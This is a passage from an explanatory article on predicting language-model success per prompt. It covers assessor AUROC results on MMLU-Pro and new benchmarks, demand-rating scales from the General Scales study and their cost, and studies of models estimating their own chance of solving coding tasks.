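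Pacchiardi and colleagues then took the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, where the results were weaker still. The best pairs were also different, so the best assessor on familiar questions may not be the best on new ones.

This is far from the AUROC of about 0.9 on data wrangling. It is also far from Pacchiardi and colleagues' description of the 2022 work, which says that smaller language models were "almost halving errors and computational costs". The 2022 assessor was actually a random forest, and it avoided almost half of the errors but only about a fifth of the runs.

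### How many prompts a user can accept

AUROC doesn't measure how many prompts an assessor would accept. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the language model is on the accepted prompts as the user rejects more prompts. At the 2022 paper's 1% threshold, rejecting 21.5% of the prompts raised GPT-3's accuracy from 55% to 69%, which is one point on such a curve.

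When a user accepts the prompts that an assessor scores highest, the curve also shows the largest share of prompts the user can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

| Prompts accepted | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% |

A user who tolerates errors on up to 20% of accepted prompts can accept seven of the ten. With a limit of 10%, the user can accept only four. The measure takes both the language model and the assessor into account, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless.

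On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions at 80% accuracy. That target isn't very demanding, since the best language model got 75% right with no rejections. The share dropped sharply at 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair.

A rough calculation shows why an AUROC of 0.7 has this effect. It assumes that a language model is right 75% of the time and that the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves determines the AUROC, and one can use that distance to calculate the share of prompts the user can accept.

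| Accuracy required | Accepted with AUROC 0.7 | Accepted with AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% | 24% | 75% |
| 95% | 3% | 58% |

An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 can filter out some failures but is little help to someone who needs 95% of the accepted answers to be right.

### Why exam questions are harder to predict

The published figures suggest some reasons for the fall from 0.9 to 0.7, though no experiment has separated them here.

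One possible explanation is that the 2022 assessor could use the varying number of worked examples in its prompts. PredictaBoard has a single result for each model and question, so its assessors could not do this. The mix of model sizes in 2022 is a less convincing explanation, because the AUROC for Davinci alone was 0.917.

Data wrangling prompts also have unusually helpful surface cues, since their format often shows which conversion the user wants. An exam question's wording shows its subject, but two questions about contract law can look alike even if the model answers only one of them correctly.

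Lucky guesses also limit how well an assessor can predict failures. Suppose a language model reliably answers half of the questions correctly and guesses the rest at random from ten options. It gets 55% right, and one in eleven of those right answers is a lucky guess. Even an assessor that perfectly identified the guessed questions would have an AUROC of only 0.95, because it could not predict which guesses would be right. For a model that reliably answers just 10% of the questions, the limit is 0.76. Guessing could therefore explain much of the poor result for weak models, but not for strong ones.

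### Rating what each prompt demands

Embeddings mostly capture what a question is about. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2026) instead describes how demanding each prompt is. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rated every prompt on 18 scales of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high).

Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate education. The other two scales measure how unusual the prompt is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, with multiple-choice questions counted as easier to guess than open ones.

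Five of the study's authors checked the ratings on a sample of 900 items. They rated the items separately, then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The ratings have some predictive value even without a trained assessor. The study estimates a language model's ability on each scale, which is roughly the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. For scale i, with ability a_i and demand d_i, it then calculates

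$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_i)}}$$

An ability of 4 and a demand of 2 give 0.88, and the reverse gives 0.12. Averaging the 18 values and the ease of guessing gave an AUROC of up to 0.757.

A random forest does better because it can learn which demands matter most for a particular model. The study trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 prompts from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and six were reasoning models.

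The researchers compared these forests with two other kinds of assessor. One was LLaMA-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the full text of the prompt. The other was a random forest that received only the average of the prompt's word embeddings.

They tested all three on new prompts from familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, after sorting the predictions into ten groups. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

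| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word averages | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Demand ratings | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| Word averages | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned LLaMA assessor ranked prompts equally well. The ratings were better calibrated and performed better on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, the LLaMA assessor's probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with fewer than 4 for the ratings.

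PredictaBoard's scores may also have been so low because its assessors had to separate easy from hard questions within a single benchmark. The word averages, though a crude description, reached 0.805 on familiar tasks, while similar descriptions in PredictaBoard rarely got near 0.7. The word averages probably did better because the 63 tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so an assessor can do well by recognising which task a prompt comes from. On new benchmarks, where recognising the task no longer helps, they fell to 0.480, slightly worse than chance.

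The same caution applies to the AUROC of 0.839 for demand ratings, because it also pools 63 tasks. A company that uses a model for one kind of work would need the AUROC for that work alone.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for a general audience, reports about 88% "accuracy" in predicting how GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The matching figures in the study are for familiar tasks, and they are AUROCs (0.882 and 0.870), not the share of predictions that were right. On new tasks, the AUROCs were 0.852 and 0.843.

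### Newer models and reasoning models

Newer models were not generally harder to predict. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, well ahead of Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, at 0.774. But reasoning models became much less predictable on new benchmarks.

| AUROC with demand ratings | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
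| o1 (reasoning) | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |

The assessors for all six reasoning models scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on new benchmarks. The *General Scales* study attributes these low scores partly to a shortage of very hard prompts. The best models still solved many prompts at the highest demand level, so the assessors had few clear failures to learn from.

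Randomness is a less likely cause. The reasoning models ran at settings that make their answers vary between runs, which limits how well anyone can predict a single result, but prediction worked well on familiar tasks at the same settings.

### What the ratings cost

The 2022 assessor needed about 1,450 simple comparisons for each prediction. The demand ratings take far more computation, because GPT-4o has to rate each new prompt 18 times. Each rating includes step-by-step reasoning and can run to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The study limited GPT-4o's own answers to 2,000 tokens, so rating a prompt could easily take more computation than answering it.

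To save computation, the ratings must use less of it than the runs they avoid. Rejecting 21.5% of prompts, as in the 2022 example, saves computation only if a run uses more than about 84 times as much as a single rating. Answering a short chatbot question uses far less than that, but an agent that works on a task for hours could use enough. The ratings may also be worthwhile if errors have very serious consequences, or if a user can reuse them to choose among many models.

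Using LLaMA-3.1-8B as the rater is one way to reduce the computation required. With this rater, AUROC was 0.803 on familiar tasks and 0.714 on new benchmarks, but the method still needs 18 ratings per prompt. The fine-tuned LLaMA assessor took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the forest, but it processes each prompt only once to make a prediction.

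Asking for fewer ratings also works surprisingly well. The researchers asked GPT-4o only to rate the prompt's difficulty from 1 to 5, then trained a forest on the answer. Its AUROC was 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, this matched the fine-tuned LLaMA and was about 0.05 below the full set of ratings. The single question looks like the better choice for a user whose main concern is cost.

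### Starting again with each new model

All these assessors need many past results from the model they predict. *General Scales* also trained a single assessor for all 15 models, and it did as well as the separate ones. But it identified each model only by a label, so it has no basis for predicting a new model's results. The 2022 assessor used the number of parameters, which many companies no longer publish.

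By 2024, companies were replacing their models so often that training a separate assessor for each version was becoming expensive. *100 instances is all you need*, published that year, instead trains an assessor on many earlier models. To predict whether a new model will succeed on a prompt, the assessor uses the model's results on a few reference prompts and an embedding of that prompt.

On familiar kinds of prompt, an assessor that needed the new model's results only on the reference prompts did about as well as one trained on the model's full results. Choosing the reference prompts at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods the researchers tried. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, all the assessors did much worse, and no method was clearly best.

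### Asking the model itself

A user with no past results could ask the language model how likely it is to succeed. Unlike GPT-3's self-assessment, this estimate comes before the model attempts the task. The model still has to process the prompt, but it only needs to output a number.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Anthropic's Claude models improved on both measures as they became more capable, while OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

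For this test, the researchers switched off the reasoning models' hidden reasoning. Otherwise a model could have solved the whole task before giving its estimate, and the prediction would have taken as much compute as running the task.

A second experiment tested how overconfidence affects decisions. The models received a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. With these payoffs, a model should accept a contract only if its chance of success is above 50%. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect predictions would earn 50 cents per contract.

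The models' choices were roughly consistent with their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After seeing their earlier results, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones hardly improved. Recalibration could also correct the overconfidence, but it would not improve that ability.

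On long tasks, a user can also save computation by stopping a run that is going badly. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes a bug in a software project over many steps. After each step, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first they got better at telling successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Later their confidence also gradually rose on the tasks they would fail, and their AUROC ended lower than it started. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked.

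Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so later models may behave differently. The tested models' confidence often rose on tasks they went on to fail, so a rule that stops a run when confidence drops would have missed many failures.
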